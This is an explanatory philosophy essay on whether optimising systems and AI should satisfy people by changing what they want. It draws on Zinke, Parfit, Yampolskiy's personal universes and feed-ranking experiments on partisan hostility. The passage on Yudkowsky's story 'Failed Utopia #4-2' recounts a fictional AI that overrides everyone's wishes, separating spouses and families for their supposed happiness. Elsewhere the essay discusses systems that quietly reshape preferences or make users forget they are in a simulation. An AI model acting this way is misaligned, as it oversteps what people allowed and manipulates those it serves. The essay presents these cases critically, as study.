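# Satisfying people by changing what they want: the ethics of preference change by optimising systems

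## What does it mean to satisfy people by changing what they want?

Suppose Ann wants an apple but has a banana. Someone could satisfy her by fetching an apple or by getting her to prefer the banana. The philosopher Alexandra Zinke uses this example in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* to distinguish changing the world to fit a want from changing the want to fit the world.

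Parents and advertisers have always changed what people want. Software now does too, often without anyone intending it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that systems built to change what people do online also change what people like, as a side effect. Changing what someone wants looks harmless in Zinke's fruit example. In Zinke's other example, a man named Ben is starving to death. One can give Ben food or try to make him want to die, and hardly anyone would say that both do him the same service. The ethics of preference change is largely an attempt to explain the difference between these cases, which first requires a few definitions.

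### Preferences, satisfaction and the feeling of it

A preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it concerns value rather than fact, belongs to someone, and compares one item with another. Psychologists sometimes reserve "desire" for an attitude to a single object, so that a preference is a comparison between two desires of different intensity. For most purposes the words are interchangeable, and Zinke uses them that way. But the psychologists' distinction shows that there are two ways to reverse Ann's ranking of the apple above the banana: making the banana more attractive to her or making the apple less so. The report that she "now prefers the banana" would be true in either case.

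A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be. In Zinke's formula, a preference that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p*, so it can be satisfied without the person knowing or feeling anything. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a survey of the view that well-being consists in getting what one wants, presents this as the standard account. Felt satisfaction, by contrast, is the person's experience of contentment.

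An example from Parfit, in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, shows the two coming apart. He meets a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again. Later the stranger is cured, and Parfit never hears of it. His preference is satisfied and he feels nothing. Now alter the story so that the stranger dies and a letter reaches Parfit with false news of a cure. He is content, and his preference is unsatisfied. (Parfit's own point was that the unknown cure does not plausibly make his life go better. Some theorists reply, as *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* reports, by counting only desires about one's own life. Whether a satisfied preference benefits anyone is a further question from whether it is satisfied.)

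The false letter matters for anyone who aims at contentment, because it produces that feeling without changing the stranger's illness or the wish for his recovery.

### Optimising systems and redirection

An optimising system is software or an institution that chooses its actions to raise some measure of people's satisfaction. The measure is a proxy for satisfaction, and often a rough one. Recommender systems, the programs that select songs, videos or posts for each user, infer preferences mainly from the user's past behaviour. Economists call these revealed preferences. According to Franklin and colleagues, the industry has largely moved away from relying on users' own ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well. They also cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without some normative assumptions, observing a person's behaviour cannot establish both how rational she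 is and what she prefers. If Ann eats the banana, she may prefer it, have settled for it, or have reached for it out of habit, and a count of bananas eaten would be the same in each case.

The moral questions about preference change mostly concern the difference between a person who has given up asking for apples and one who has come to love bananas. They therefore presuppose something closer to the mentalist view, which holds that preferences are states of mind distinct from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute between mentalists and behaviourists, for whom preferences only summarise patterns of choice. The behaviourist view, which some economists hold, may work well for predicting demand, but it would treat these two people as the same case.

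Redirection is deliberately moving a person from one source of satisfaction to another that is easier to supply. This excludes tastes that merely drift and the unintended side effects that worry Franklin and colleagues. Someone who wants an apple might be redirected to a banana because the banana is cheaper, because there is no apple, or because somebody else wants the only one. Zinke's case of newlyweds who want different honeymoons is of this last kind.

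### Four ways of redirecting a person

One way is to change the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a guest, Erna, who is offered the last apple in a bowl for dessert. She takes nothing out of politeness, but would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. A host who adds an orange therefore changes what Erna takes without changing her appetite or her manners. Cafeteria managers do something comparable when they put healthier food at eye level. This is a stock example of a nudge, which the same encyclopedia's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains as a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone introduces deliberately to get people to choose better.

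Changing people's options changes what they choose, but it may not change what they prefer. If a shop stocks only bananas, Ann buys a banana but still prefers apples, so the shop has changed her spending without satisfying her preference. The way options are presented can also change the preference itself. In a model by Dietrich and List (2010), people's preferences depend on which properties of the options are salient to them, and change when properties become salient or stop being salient. A sign about how filling bananas are could make Ann prefer them to apples, even if she already knew they were filling.

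A person can also redirect Ann by changing her beliefs. Someone who comes to believe that fluoride prevents cavities will tend to prefer fluoride toothpaste, and may drop the preference on ceasing to believe it. Richard Jeffrey gave this kind of change a simple mathematical form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The utility of an option X, written U(X), is the average value of all the possible worlds in which X is true, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one. When the person accepts a new proposition A, the utility of X becomes that of A and X together:

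U_A(X) = U(A ∩ X)

Suppose Ann values eating the apple at 8, a ripe banana at 10 and an unripe one at 2, and she thinks the banana in her bag is equally likely to be ripe or unripe. The banana's expected value to her is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so she prefers the apple. If someone tells her the banana is ripe and she believes it, its expected value rises to 10 and she prefers the banana, even though the three values she started with haven't changed.

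The arithmetic is the same if Ann has been told a lie. She prefers the banana and gets it, but it turns out to be something she values at 2, when she could have had an apple she values at 8. Her preference between the two fruits is satisfied, but the values that produced it are served less well than before. So redirection through beliefs can be the least intrusive of the four ways or a fraud, depending on whether the beliefs are true.

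Changing habits through exposure works more slowly. Heathwood quotes the philosopher James Griffin, who says that giving him caviar now would do him no favour "unless it is part of some well-conceived training for my palate". Such training changes how much a person values the taste, which Jeffrey's model cannot represent because it holds the value of each possible world fixed. In Zinke's example, a parent whose teenage daughter sings terribly but is set on becoming a pop star might foster her interest in painting or sport until the old ambition fades. Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which what is available shapes what people do, what they do shapes what they like, and what they like shapes what they do next. They add that people tend to prefer activities they find easy, so practice itself leads them to prefer an activity. Their framework draws on other researchers' findings to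 propose which factors influence which, but it does not estimate how strong any of these influences are.

The remaining way is to alter the desire directly rather than through evidence or experience. Philosophers usually illustrate this with hypnosis, conditioning, subliminal advertising or brain surgery. It is largely a limiting case. According to the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, the power of hypnosis, conditioning and subliminal messages is almost certainly much exaggerated, and direct neurological engineering appears there as something writers on free will imagine. The case is still useful to consider, and it is less simple than it sounds. Preferences form an ordering, so nobody can change one alone. Suppose Ann ranks apples above pears and pears above bananas, and a device makes her prefer bananas to apples. Her new ranking could be banana, apple, pear or banana, pear, apple.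 Whoever builds the device has to decide where pears go, or leave it to chance, even though nobody set out to change how she ranks pears.

People who know that a desire was implanted in them may also not treat it as a reason to act. Elijah Millgram, whose argument the encyclopedia reports, imagines a car salesman who makes himself like the useless accessories he sells. He later loses the job, and the dealer offers him a car with every accessory fitted. He remembers how he came to like them and chooses not to act on the liking. If Millgram is right, a directly altered desire gives its owner a reason to act only if the person forgets the alteration or much of the rest of their outlook changes to support it.

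The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in prices, income and information can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing without any change in underlying tastes. If they were right about everything, the lines between the four would blur, because exposure and direct alteration would be changes in options or beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that belief-based models can explain so much. Hormones and blood sugar are linked to what people seek out, people sense that their own tastes have changed, and notions such as self-restraint are hard to understand if tastes never change. The doubt seems justified, since being able to describe a smoker as having stable preferences does not establish that the smoker has them.

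### Wants about wants

People also have preferences about their own preferences, called higher-order preferences. The usual example is the addict who prefers not to prefer smoking. In Zinke's scheme, a first-order preference is about the world (an apple, a trip to the mountains), a second-order preference is about first-order ones, and so on. Franklin and colleagues separate preferences about which preferences to have from preferences about how one comes to have them. For example, Ann might be glad to like bananas but still object to acquiring the taste under hypnosis. Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

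Zinke argues that higher-order preferences generally do not protect lower ones. If Ann wants nobody to tamper with her taste in fruit, then tampering frustrates that want, and the total of satisfied preferences may fall. But a system could start at the top of the hierarchy, removing her wish to be left alone before changing her taste, and so frustrate no preference that she still holds. If the hierarchy has no top, the system could change every relevant level at once. Zinke allows one exception, a preference that covers itself, such as the wish that nobody interfere with any of one's preferences, including this one. Changing this preference violates it, and Zinke can say only that enough satisfaction elsewhere might outweigh the loss. This is a large concession, because people who object to having their minds altered rarely hold a separate objection for each level, but rather one general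 objection that plausibly covers itself.

Ann might make three different moral complaints, about consent, manipulation or paternalism. Consent is a person's valid permission for something that others would otherwise have no right to do to her. The question is whether Ann can validly permit a change in the very preferences she would judge by. Manipulation is influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person, though philosophers disagree about the test for it. Here the question is whether the method of redirecting Ann's preferences wrongs her, whatever the result. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices or autonomy without her consent, for her own good. This complaint is about who may decide that Ann would be better off liking bananas.

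The complaints can overlap. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though they agree much less about which influences count as manipulation. But one complaint can also apply without another. A grocer who hypnotises customers to clear a surplus of bananas manipulates them, but not paternalistically, because he isn't acting for their good. A hospital that openly takes salt off the menu for its patients' health, without asking them, acts paternalistically but doesn't hide anything.

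### A formula that fits both routes

The choice between changing the world and changing what people want is most pressing for preference utilitarianism. In its simplest form, this moral theory holds that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction. Zinke points out that this formula does not tell us to change the world, though nearly everyone reads it as an instruction to find out what people want and supply it.

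Suppose Ann's preference for the apple has a strength of 5, and that a satisfied preference counts at its strength and an unsatisfied one counts as zero. Fetching the apple yields 5. Replacing her preference with an equally strong one for the banana in her hand also yields 5, so the theory rates the two actions as equally good. Now suppose that the only apple belongs to a neighbour who wants it with a strength of 3. Taking it for Ann yields 5, because the neighbour's preference goes unsatisfied. Changing Ann's preference yields 8, because both preferences are then satisfied, so the theory now requires the change. It would also require the change without the neighbour if Ann's new preference could be made stronger than the old one. Zinke quotes John Rawls, who draws the general consequence that someone who cares only about the amount of satisfaction must be ready "even to abandon attachments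 and loyalties" when a more satisfied life is on offer.

Refining the theory does not obviously help. Many of its defenders count only the preferences a person would have after calm and fully informed reflection, but Zinke holds that her cases for changing preferences apply to those preferences too. Heathwood describes another version, based on a person's preferences about her life as a whole, so that Ann might rank a life with fewer satisfied wants above one with more. This gives weight to her objection to becoming a contented stranger to herself, but only while she holds it, and somebody could change her preferences about her whole life too.

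A preference utilitarian can add a rule that we should satisfy the wants people already have, and change those wants only when they can't be satisfied. This would protect everyone from a machine that made them want whatever is already the case. Zinke doubts that preference utilitarianism can justify the rule. The reasons that come to mind are the person's autonomy, her identity, or her authorship of her own preferences, and none of these is a measure of how much preferences are satisfied.

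## Could steering people toward other satisfactions end conflicts between them?

Redirection looks most useful when two people want things that cannot both happen. Giving people what they want doesn't help then, because whatever satisfies one frustrates the other. This is one of Zinke's two main arguments for changing preferences. In her example, the newlyweds Ann and Ben disagree about their honeymoon. Ann wants to go to the mountains and Ben wants to go to the sea. They can't afford both and are too much in love to go separately, so they ask a friend what to do.

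Zinke argues that a friend who wants to maximise preference satisfaction should try to change Ann's preferences, or Ben's, or both. That would give the couple a holiday they both want. But it matters a good deal to Ann and Ben which of them has to change, and Zinke leaves this open. The rule of satisfying existing wants where possible, and changing them only where it is not, permits a change here but also gives no way to choose whose wants to change.

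### Whose preference should change?

Suppose that going to the mountains together is worth 10 to Ann and 4 to Ben, and going to the sea together is worth 4 to Ann and 10 to Ben. An optimising system can reverse either person's ranking by swapping their two values. Reversing Ann's ranking would put her through effort and distress equal to a loss of 1, and reversing Ben's would put him through a loss of 5.

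| What happens | Ann | Ben | Cost | Total | Total by their original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains, nobody changes | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Sea, nobody changes | 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Sea, Ann changes | 10 | 10 | 1 | 19 | 13 |
| Mountains, Ben changes | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 9 |

A system that maximises the total changes only Ann. If it reversed both rankings, Ann and Ben would swap sides and still disagree, and the changes would take 6 off the total. If it moved each of them halfway, both places would be worth 7 to both people. They would no longer disagree, but the total would be 14 minus 3 for the changes (supposing that half a change takes off half as much), or 11, which is worse than leaving them alone.

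Ann could still be the one redirected even if she cared more about the holiday than Ben did. Suppose the mountains are worth 100 to her and everything else stays the same. Without redirection, a utilitarian would send the couple to the mountains, for a total of 104. But reversing Ann's ranking so that the sea is worth 100 to her yields 100 + 10 − 1 = 109, while reversing Ben's yields only 105. Whichever of them changes, both end up with a favourite worth as much to them as their old one, so the comparison depends only on the loss involved in changing them, not on how strong their original wants were. That loss may well be greater for strong wants, but where it isn't, their strength doesn't protect them.

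This may not matter much for one holiday. But couples also disagree about where to live, whose parents to visit and how to bring up children. If Ann is generally easier to change, and the stakes are similar each time, the system will settle every dispute by changing what Ann wants rather than what Ben wants.

This has some merit. If changing is five times harder for Ben, asking him to do it imposes more hardship for the same result, and among friends the person who minds least usually gives way. This is a good defence if being easy to change means that Ann minds little. But she may be easy to change because she is young, depends on Ben's income, or had parents who raised her to yield. The arrangement also rewards stubbornness. If both of them could raise the difficulty of changing them above 6, the system would leave both alone, so each has a reason to become as hard to change as possible.

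Ann and Ben could take turns instead, going to the mountains one year and the sea the next. Each would then average 7 a year, for a total of 14. A maximiser would reject this, because changing Ann yields 19 in the first year and 20 in every later year if the change lasts. They could also take turns at changing, Ann over holidays and Ben over where to live. If the numbers are the same in both disputes, this yields 19 + 15 = 34, compared with 38 for changing Ann both times. Many people would think fairness worth the loss of 4, but a theory on which only satisfaction counts gives no reason to accept that loss.

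Equal burdens might also mean equal hardship rather than equal numbers of changes. In that case Ann should change five times for each time Ben does. This seems acceptable if we measure hardship by how much each of them suffers, but it would exploit Ann if we measure only how much each of them resists.

Compensation raises a different problem, because the amount Ann is owed depends on whether her old or new preferences are used to calculate it. Take the average of 7 from turn-taking as the fair starting point. Once she has changed, Ann values the sea at 10, less 1 for the change itself, which leaves her with 9. She is better off than before and is owed nothing. By the preferences she had when the couple asked for advice, the sea is worth 4 and she is left with 3. She is then short by 4, while Ben has gained only 3, so he could not make up her loss even by handing over everything he gained.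 As the last column of the table shows, changing Ann and going to the sea is slightly worse by the couple's original preferences than simply going to the sea. The whole benefit comes from counting her new preference instead of her old one, and whether satisfying the new one benefits her at all is disputed.

Ann might resent always being the one who changes, and her resentment counts as a preference too. But a system could follow Zinke's advice and remove that objection first. If Ann's sense of fairness is as easy to change as her taste in holidays, this would take little extra effort.

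In a footnote, Zinke also mentions a man called Cen who wants to torture a cat. She suggests that perverse desires like this create conflicts too, since the cat wants something else. Suppose someone invents a cheap drug that makes cats enjoy being hurt, while Cen's cruelty would take years of therapy to cure. The arithmetic above implies that we should drug the cat. Hardly anyone would agree, because Cen's desire is at fault and he should change, however hard that is. So before comparing how hard it would be to change each party, we need some view about what each is entitled to want, and preference utilitarianism does not supply one.

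### Conflicts that redirection can and cannot end

Redirection is most likely to work when people have rival claims to a scarce good. If two families want the same flat because it is near a good school, and another flat near a good school is empty, someone could persuade one family to want that one instead. The substitute has to serve the same purpose as the original, and it has to be plentiful enough not to start a new conflict. Neither condition holds when people want to come first. A runner who wants to win a race could take up chess instead, but would still be competing with others who want to win.

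A conflict can end this way and still end unjustly. If the flat already belonged to the family that gave it up, somebody has talked them out of their property, and a victim's acceptance of a wrong doesn't undo it.

Conflicts are harder to resolve this way when someone wants a particular person's love or respect. Suppose Dan loves Ann, who doesn't want him. Steering him toward someone else may be the kindest thing his friends can do, but it ends the conflict by getting Dan to give up what he wanted. While he still loves Ann, an equally charming substitute would seem irrelevant to him, and the prospect of no longer caring about her would seem a further loss. A system could instead change Ann so that she loves him, but this probably wouldn't give Dan what he wanted either, because people who want someone's love or respect usually want that person to have their own reasons for giving it.

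The honeymoon is partly a conflict of this sort. Ann and Ben disagree about where to go, which is a problem because each wants to go with the other. If they no longer cared about going together, and could afford two single tickets, Ann could have her mountains and Ben his sea, for a total of 20 less the cost of the change. A system that could cool their affection at a total cost of less than 1 would choose this over changing Ann's taste in holidays, even though it would end the marriage.

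People also want others to live in certain ways. A father wants his grown-up daughter to keep the family's religion, and she wants to leave it. They are not competing for anything, so the dispute can't be settled by supplying more of something. The father can come to care less about her religion, or the daughter can come to believe again. Here too most people would say that the father should be the one to adjust, because it is her life. A system that minimised effort would convert the daughter if she were the more suggestible of the two. In a dispute between a majority and a minority, it would also tend to change the minority, because if each person takes the same effort to change, changing one million people takes less effort than changing nine million.

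### A universe for each person

Perhaps nobody would have to give way if everyone had a separate world. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes this as a way for a future AI to serve people who disagree. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, divides the task of building an AI that respects everybody's values into three parts: finding out what each person values, combining these values in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes someone will solve the first. He thinks the second is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, and cites results in voting theory, including Kenneth Arrow's. He therefore suggests skipping the second part and giving each person a simulated universe, run by a superintelligent system that keeps adjusting it to that person's values.

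Yampolskiy expects simulations to become so convincing that nobody could tell them from reality. People might enter them as software copies of themselves, or in their own bodies while robots looked after their physical needs. The simulated people they met could be what philosophers call zombies, which behave like people but experience nothing. A user could be a king or a slave, or live as a villain without harming anyone, and could undo any action they regretted. Yampolskiy also thinks there would be enough simulated universes for everyone, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of them.

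Giving each person a simulated universe would resolve many rival claims. If Ann and Ben want the same lake house, each can have it. The proposal also seems to change the world to fit people's wants, which is the more respectable side of Zinke's distinction. But it does this only for wants that a simulation can satisfy. Suppose Ann wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains with Ben. In her universe she walks there with a figure that looks and talks like him, while the real Ben is at a simulated seaside with a figure that looks like her. She may be as content as Parfit with his false letter, but her want is unsatisfied because Ben is not with her.

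Yampolskiy suggests that it is probably desirable for users to "forget", by some technological means, that they are in a simulation, so that they avoid solipsism syndrome, the sense that nothing outside one's own mind is real. Forgetting would make Ann more content, but it would do so by giving her a false belief about the very thing she cares about, and she would no longer know that she had anything to complain about. Yampolskiy acknowledges that researchers should study how living in a "fake" world affects people's well-being even when they cannot tell it from the real one. But Ann's want could go unsatisfied even if her psychological well-being were perfect.

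She and Ben could share a universe instead. Yampolskiy allows two or more people to do this if they come to accept a set of values that satisfies them all. Because the shared world would fit each of them less well than a private one, he says they should have a "divorce" option. This is sensible, but Ann and Ben would still have to agree about mountains and sea, and coming to accept shared values may well involve one of them changing. The option to leave protects the partner who is asked to give up too much, but it also gives more bargaining power to the partner who would mind separation less. If Ben would be fairly happy alone with his simulated Ann, and Ann could not bear a simulated Ben, he can insist on the sea.

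The divorce option is also of little use to someone who has forgotten that she lives in a simulation, because she does not know that there is anywhere else to go. Yampolskiy proposes collecting users' opinions both from inside their universes and from outside, while they watch recordings of themselves. That would help if the system regularly woke people up and asked them whether they wanted to go back. The system would then have to decide whether to follow what people want when they are awake or what they wanted when they were content and had forgotten.

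The proposal doesn't offer much to people who want others to live in a certain way. The father could have a universe with a devout daughter in it, but his actual daughter would be as irreligious as before. Yampolskiy recognises this difficulty. He claims his approach is better for everyone except those who value making things worse for others, and warns that people who want to stop others from determining their own lives might try to sabotage the simulations or the real world that runs them. That exception covers spiteful people, but it doesn't obviously cover the father, who thinks he wants the best for his daughter. A small conflict over scarce goods also remains, since something has to allocate computing resources among the universes. Yampolskiy calls a personal universe "a place where virtually everyone can be happy". He may be right, but Ann wanted more than happiness, and the rest of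 what she wanted is harder to provide.

### Substitutes for a marriage

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, imagined a related arrangement in his short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009). A man called Stephen Grass wakes up in a stone cell with a beautiful woman, and an artificial intelligence explains why he is there. Its maker wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions to follow. Above all, he made sure that it would never want to tamper with human minds. It has concluded that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy, and that making them happier together would require altering their minds. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women to a distant place of their own. It has also created ideal partners for both, including the woman in the cell, who is five minutes old.

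Stephen has a wife, Helen, and a daughter. Both are safe, but he will not see them for a long time, and the AI predicts that Helen won't stay faithful for the decades he would need to reach her. It has also stopped him ageing and made lethal violence impossible. It expects humanity to be considerably happier starting about a week later. Stephen tells it to die, as nearly everyone else has. Once more than ninety per cent of people have done so, the AI shuts down, as one of its precautions requires, but leaves its arrangements in place.

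Unlike the inhabitants of Yampolskiy's universes, Stephen is not deceived about where he is or who is with him. The AI changes his options rather than altering his desires directly, and it can predict that his desires will follow. The story is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that a ban on tampering with minds would protect people from redirection, because a system that can choose everything around a person has little need to alter the person's mind directly.

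Many readers nonetheless defended the outcome in online discussion of the story, and some of their arguments are good. Nobody in the story's world grows old or commits murder, so it is hard to call it a disaster compared with the actual world, where people die every day. Yudkowsky said in the discussion that he would probably choose it over the present, because it would leave more time to build something better. Some readers pointed out that the separation need not be permanent. Another argued that if Stephen really loves Helen, he wants her to be happy and should take some comfort in knowing that she will be.

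The comparison with the actual world is persuasive, but it counts the benefits of not dying as benefits of the new partners. The AI could have cured ageing and left the marriages alone. One reader suggested a variation that isolates the change of partners, in which an AI works out that everybody would be happier with a different human partner, breaks up every couple, pairs them all off again and keeps the former partners far apart. The case for this rests on the exchange alone and is much weaker. Stephen does want Helen to be happy, but he also wants to be the one she shares her happiness with, and to keep his promises to her. Similarly, a parent whose child has been adopted by a loving family on another continent may be glad that the child is happy and still have lost the child.

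The readers are right that people in Stephen's position may come to prefer their new lives, and even be grateful for them. If later approval were all that mattered, the AI would have been right to ignore their objections. But almost any policy that succeeds in redirecting people will earn their approval, so that approval is weak evidence that the exchange was a good one.

Other readers complained that the story treats men and women as if they mattered to each other only as romantic partners. Stephen loses his daughter as well as his wife, and other people would lose sisters, friends and colleagues. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to redirection in general. A substitute is chosen to satisfy one want, but people usually have many other wants that involve the original.

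In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, an essay from the same month, Yudkowsky (2009) gives a more theoretical objection to substitute partners. He argues that romance between two minds is among the most complicated things in human life, because each partner responds to the other's feelings as well as having their own. If people turned to partners without minds, they would keep the pleasure but lose the complexity, and he thinks human existence would be poorer. This is a reasonable worry about people who prefer AI companions to human ones, but it can't be what is wrong in the story, where the new partners are conscious and have feelings of their own. The woman in the cell is distressed by what has happened and says she would never have done it. A relationship with her could be as complicated as any other, but the exchange would still take Helen from Stephen.

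Yudkowsky would like humanity to stay together, but he admits in the essay that he can't quite argue that this wish should bind people who don't share it. If two people both want to leave each other for ideal substitutes, his only objection is that he finds this sad. He also proposes "a few psychological nudges" to the behaviour or desires of both sexes, betting without evidence that these could remove most of the needless frustration between them. Although substitute partners alarm him so much, he would accept a modest amount of preference change, provided that both sides change and they stay together. The AI in the story could not consider this, because its maker had ruled out altering people's minds.

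### How mediation differs

A mediator would begin by asking Ann and Ben why they want what they want. Perhaps Ann likes long walks and Ben likes to swim. Then they might both be happy on a coast with high cliffs, which neither had thought of. If this is worth 8 to each of them (again an invented number), the total is 16, more than for either of their original options. They now know of another option, and may rank particular places differently as a result, but their tastes and the values behind the ranking haven't changed.

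A maximiser would still choose to change what Ann wants, because that gives a total of 19. But under the couple's original preferences, the cliffs score 16 and changing Ann scores only 13. So mediation and redirection lead to different holidays even when both are available and would work.

In practice, the line between mediation and redirection is not sharp. People who listen to each other often come away wanting something different, and a mediator who senses that Ann is more likely to give way may press her harder to get a settlement. This differs from redirection mainly because Ann knows what the mediator is trying to do and can refuse the result. If she can't refuse, or doesn't know that anybody is trying to influence her, calling the process mediation makes little difference to her.

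Mediation can also fail, because there may be no option that both sides would accept. This can happen in a dispute over religion. The parties then have to live with their disagreement, and it matters how much they hate each other.

### Turning down the hostility

Researchers have tested whether software can reduce this kind of hatred by changing what people see on social media. In earlier field experiments that showed people more content from the other side, hostility between political parties fell in one case and rose in another. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no evidence that a chronological feed or fewer posts from like-minded sources changed political attitudes. More recent studies have targeted hostile posts instead.

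*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compared several versions of a fixed feed. People who saw a version with antidemocratic and hostile posts moved down the page reported less animosity toward the other party than people who saw a feed ranked by engagement, though the difference was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation. Removing and replacing the posts had a slightly smaller effect. According to the paper, leaving the posts in place with a content warning backfired by making some conservatives more hostile, although the overall test found no significant difference between the parties in their responses to the feeds. If the backfire is real, it is awkward for anyone who hopes to reduce hostility openly, because the interventions that worked quietly changed what people saw instead of telling them what was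 wrong with a post.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the idea on people's own X feeds. In the summer before the 2024 US election, they recruited Democrats and Republicans who agreed to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. In one experiment the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted extra ones that matched the participant's politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds were left unchanged. The intervention ran for a week, after three days without it, and 1,256 people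 completed the study.

The participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). In the survey after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to roughly three years of change in partisan animosity in the United States, which is accurate but sounds larger than a change of about two degrees out of a hundred.

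The effects on emotions were larger but did not last as long. In short surveys placed in the feed itself, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4 when the feed showed fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts when it showed more. The final survey, taken the day after the experiment, found no significant effect on emotions. Because there was no later survey, nobody knows whether the warmer feelings toward the other party lasted beyond that day.

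The experiment, then, changed people's feelings. Piccardi and colleagues do not report that anyone came to want a different tax rate or abortion law, and there is no reason to assume that anyone did. A Democrat and a Republican can feel warmer toward each other and still have incompatible preferences about how the country should be run, just as Ann and Ben can stop shouting and still disagree about the sea. Warmer feelings might make it easier for them to compromise, which would be a good reason to want such a feed, but the two sides would still have to work out the compromise themselves.

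The intervention seems fairer than changing Ann. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how much their feelings shifted, so there is no sign that the software worked by softening one side. But with effects this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It is also unclear how much say people would have if a platform did this to everyone. The participants had consented to a study, but about three quarters said they noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X.

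The gentler ranking did not significantly change how long people spent on the site or how often they shared posts, so a platform might not lose business by adopting it. But hostility may be easier to raise than to lower. The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent and warmed people's feelings by about two degrees, while in the other experiment a 23 per cent increase in exposure cooled them by about as much.

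## Is a person better off for having been given wants that are already met?

When a system changes Ann's preference from the mountains to the sea, the reason to think it has helped her is that she then gets what she wants. Derek Parfit doubted that this is enough. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines offering to improve a person's life with an addictive drug. After the first injection, the person will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another. The desire isn't painful unless it goes unfulfilled for an hour, and the injections are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Parfit promises ample supplies, so the person can always fulfil the desire at once, and the rest of their life will go on as before.

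Few people would accept this offer, but some theories of well-being imply that they should. Parfit calls a theory summative if it assigns each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, in proportion to its strength, and adds them up. Suppose each morning's desire has a strength of 9, and the person's wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2. These numbers are invented, but Parfit does suppose that the wish is weaker than the desire. Each day adds 9 and subtracts 2, so on a summative theory the addict is 2,555 better off after a year.

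Parfit argues that ignoring desires people would rather not have does not repair the theory. Someone in great pain strongly wants it to stop and would rather not have that desire either, so if such desires didn't count, great pain could not be bad for anyone. He prefers global theories, which count only preferences about one's life as a whole or about some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, the addict would rather not be addicted, and a global theory counts only this preference. It leaves out the cravings because the addict already took them into account in forming that preference.

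Heathwood defends the summative theories in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*. He doubts that anyone could strongly want an injection, keep wanting it while knowing it was happening, and get no pleasure from it. Parfit himself holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it at the time. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, Parfit is like a friend who introduces someone to morning coffee. The wish not to be addicted would then resemble an aversion to innocent pleasures left over from a severe religious upbringing. It would be best to lose the aversion, and second best to enjoy the pleasures despite it.

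Heathwood also finds the notion of a global preference unclear. The addict's craving for this morning's injection might count as global too, since the injection is a part of the addict's life that the addict can consider as a whole.

The comparison with coffee is good, but it changes the example by making the injections pleasant. The pleasure may then be what benefits the addict, and we still don't know whether satisfying a want would do any good without it.

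### Wants that cost nothing to meet

*Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich 2023) describes a case in which the new desire brings no pleasure. On turning 80, Gertrude forms the desire to live past 70. She wants this for its own sake and doesn't feel glad or grateful that she has done it. On a summative theory, she is immediately better off because the desire is already satisfied, and she gains again if she goes on to want to live past 65, 60 and 55. This is very hard to believe. A global theory doesn't avoid the problem, because desires about how long she lives concern her whole life.

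Defenders of desire theories often accept that satisfying odd desires can be good for people, so counting blades of grass may be good for someone who really loves it. Hemmerich points out that this position is less attractive when it is applied to people who have no such interest to begin with. It implies that someone who cares nothing for arithmetic would be better off for coming to want 396 + 575 to equal 971. An optimising system could then improve people's lives without limit just by giving them wants that are already met.

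Excluding such desires is difficult. If we ignore any desire that is already satisfied when it forms, Dorothy benefits if she forms the wish to live past 50 a second before her fiftieth birthday, but not if she forms it a second later. Suppose we also ignore desires that are almost certain to be satisfied without anyone's effort. Eve longs to see her friend Florence, and neither knows that they are sitting in the same train carriage and will meet when they get off. Under this rule, the meeting does Eve no good, although it would have done her good if they had arranged to have coffee.

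For redirection, a narrower rule might be enough. It would ignore a desire only if someone gave it to a person because it was already satisfied. Dorothy's and Eve's desires would count, since nobody gave them those desires. But the rule makes the benefit depend on where a desire came from, and a theory on which only satisfaction matters gives no reason for that. The rule would also exclude changes that seem good, as when a friend teaches Ann to love the birds already in her garden.

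### Feeling satisfied

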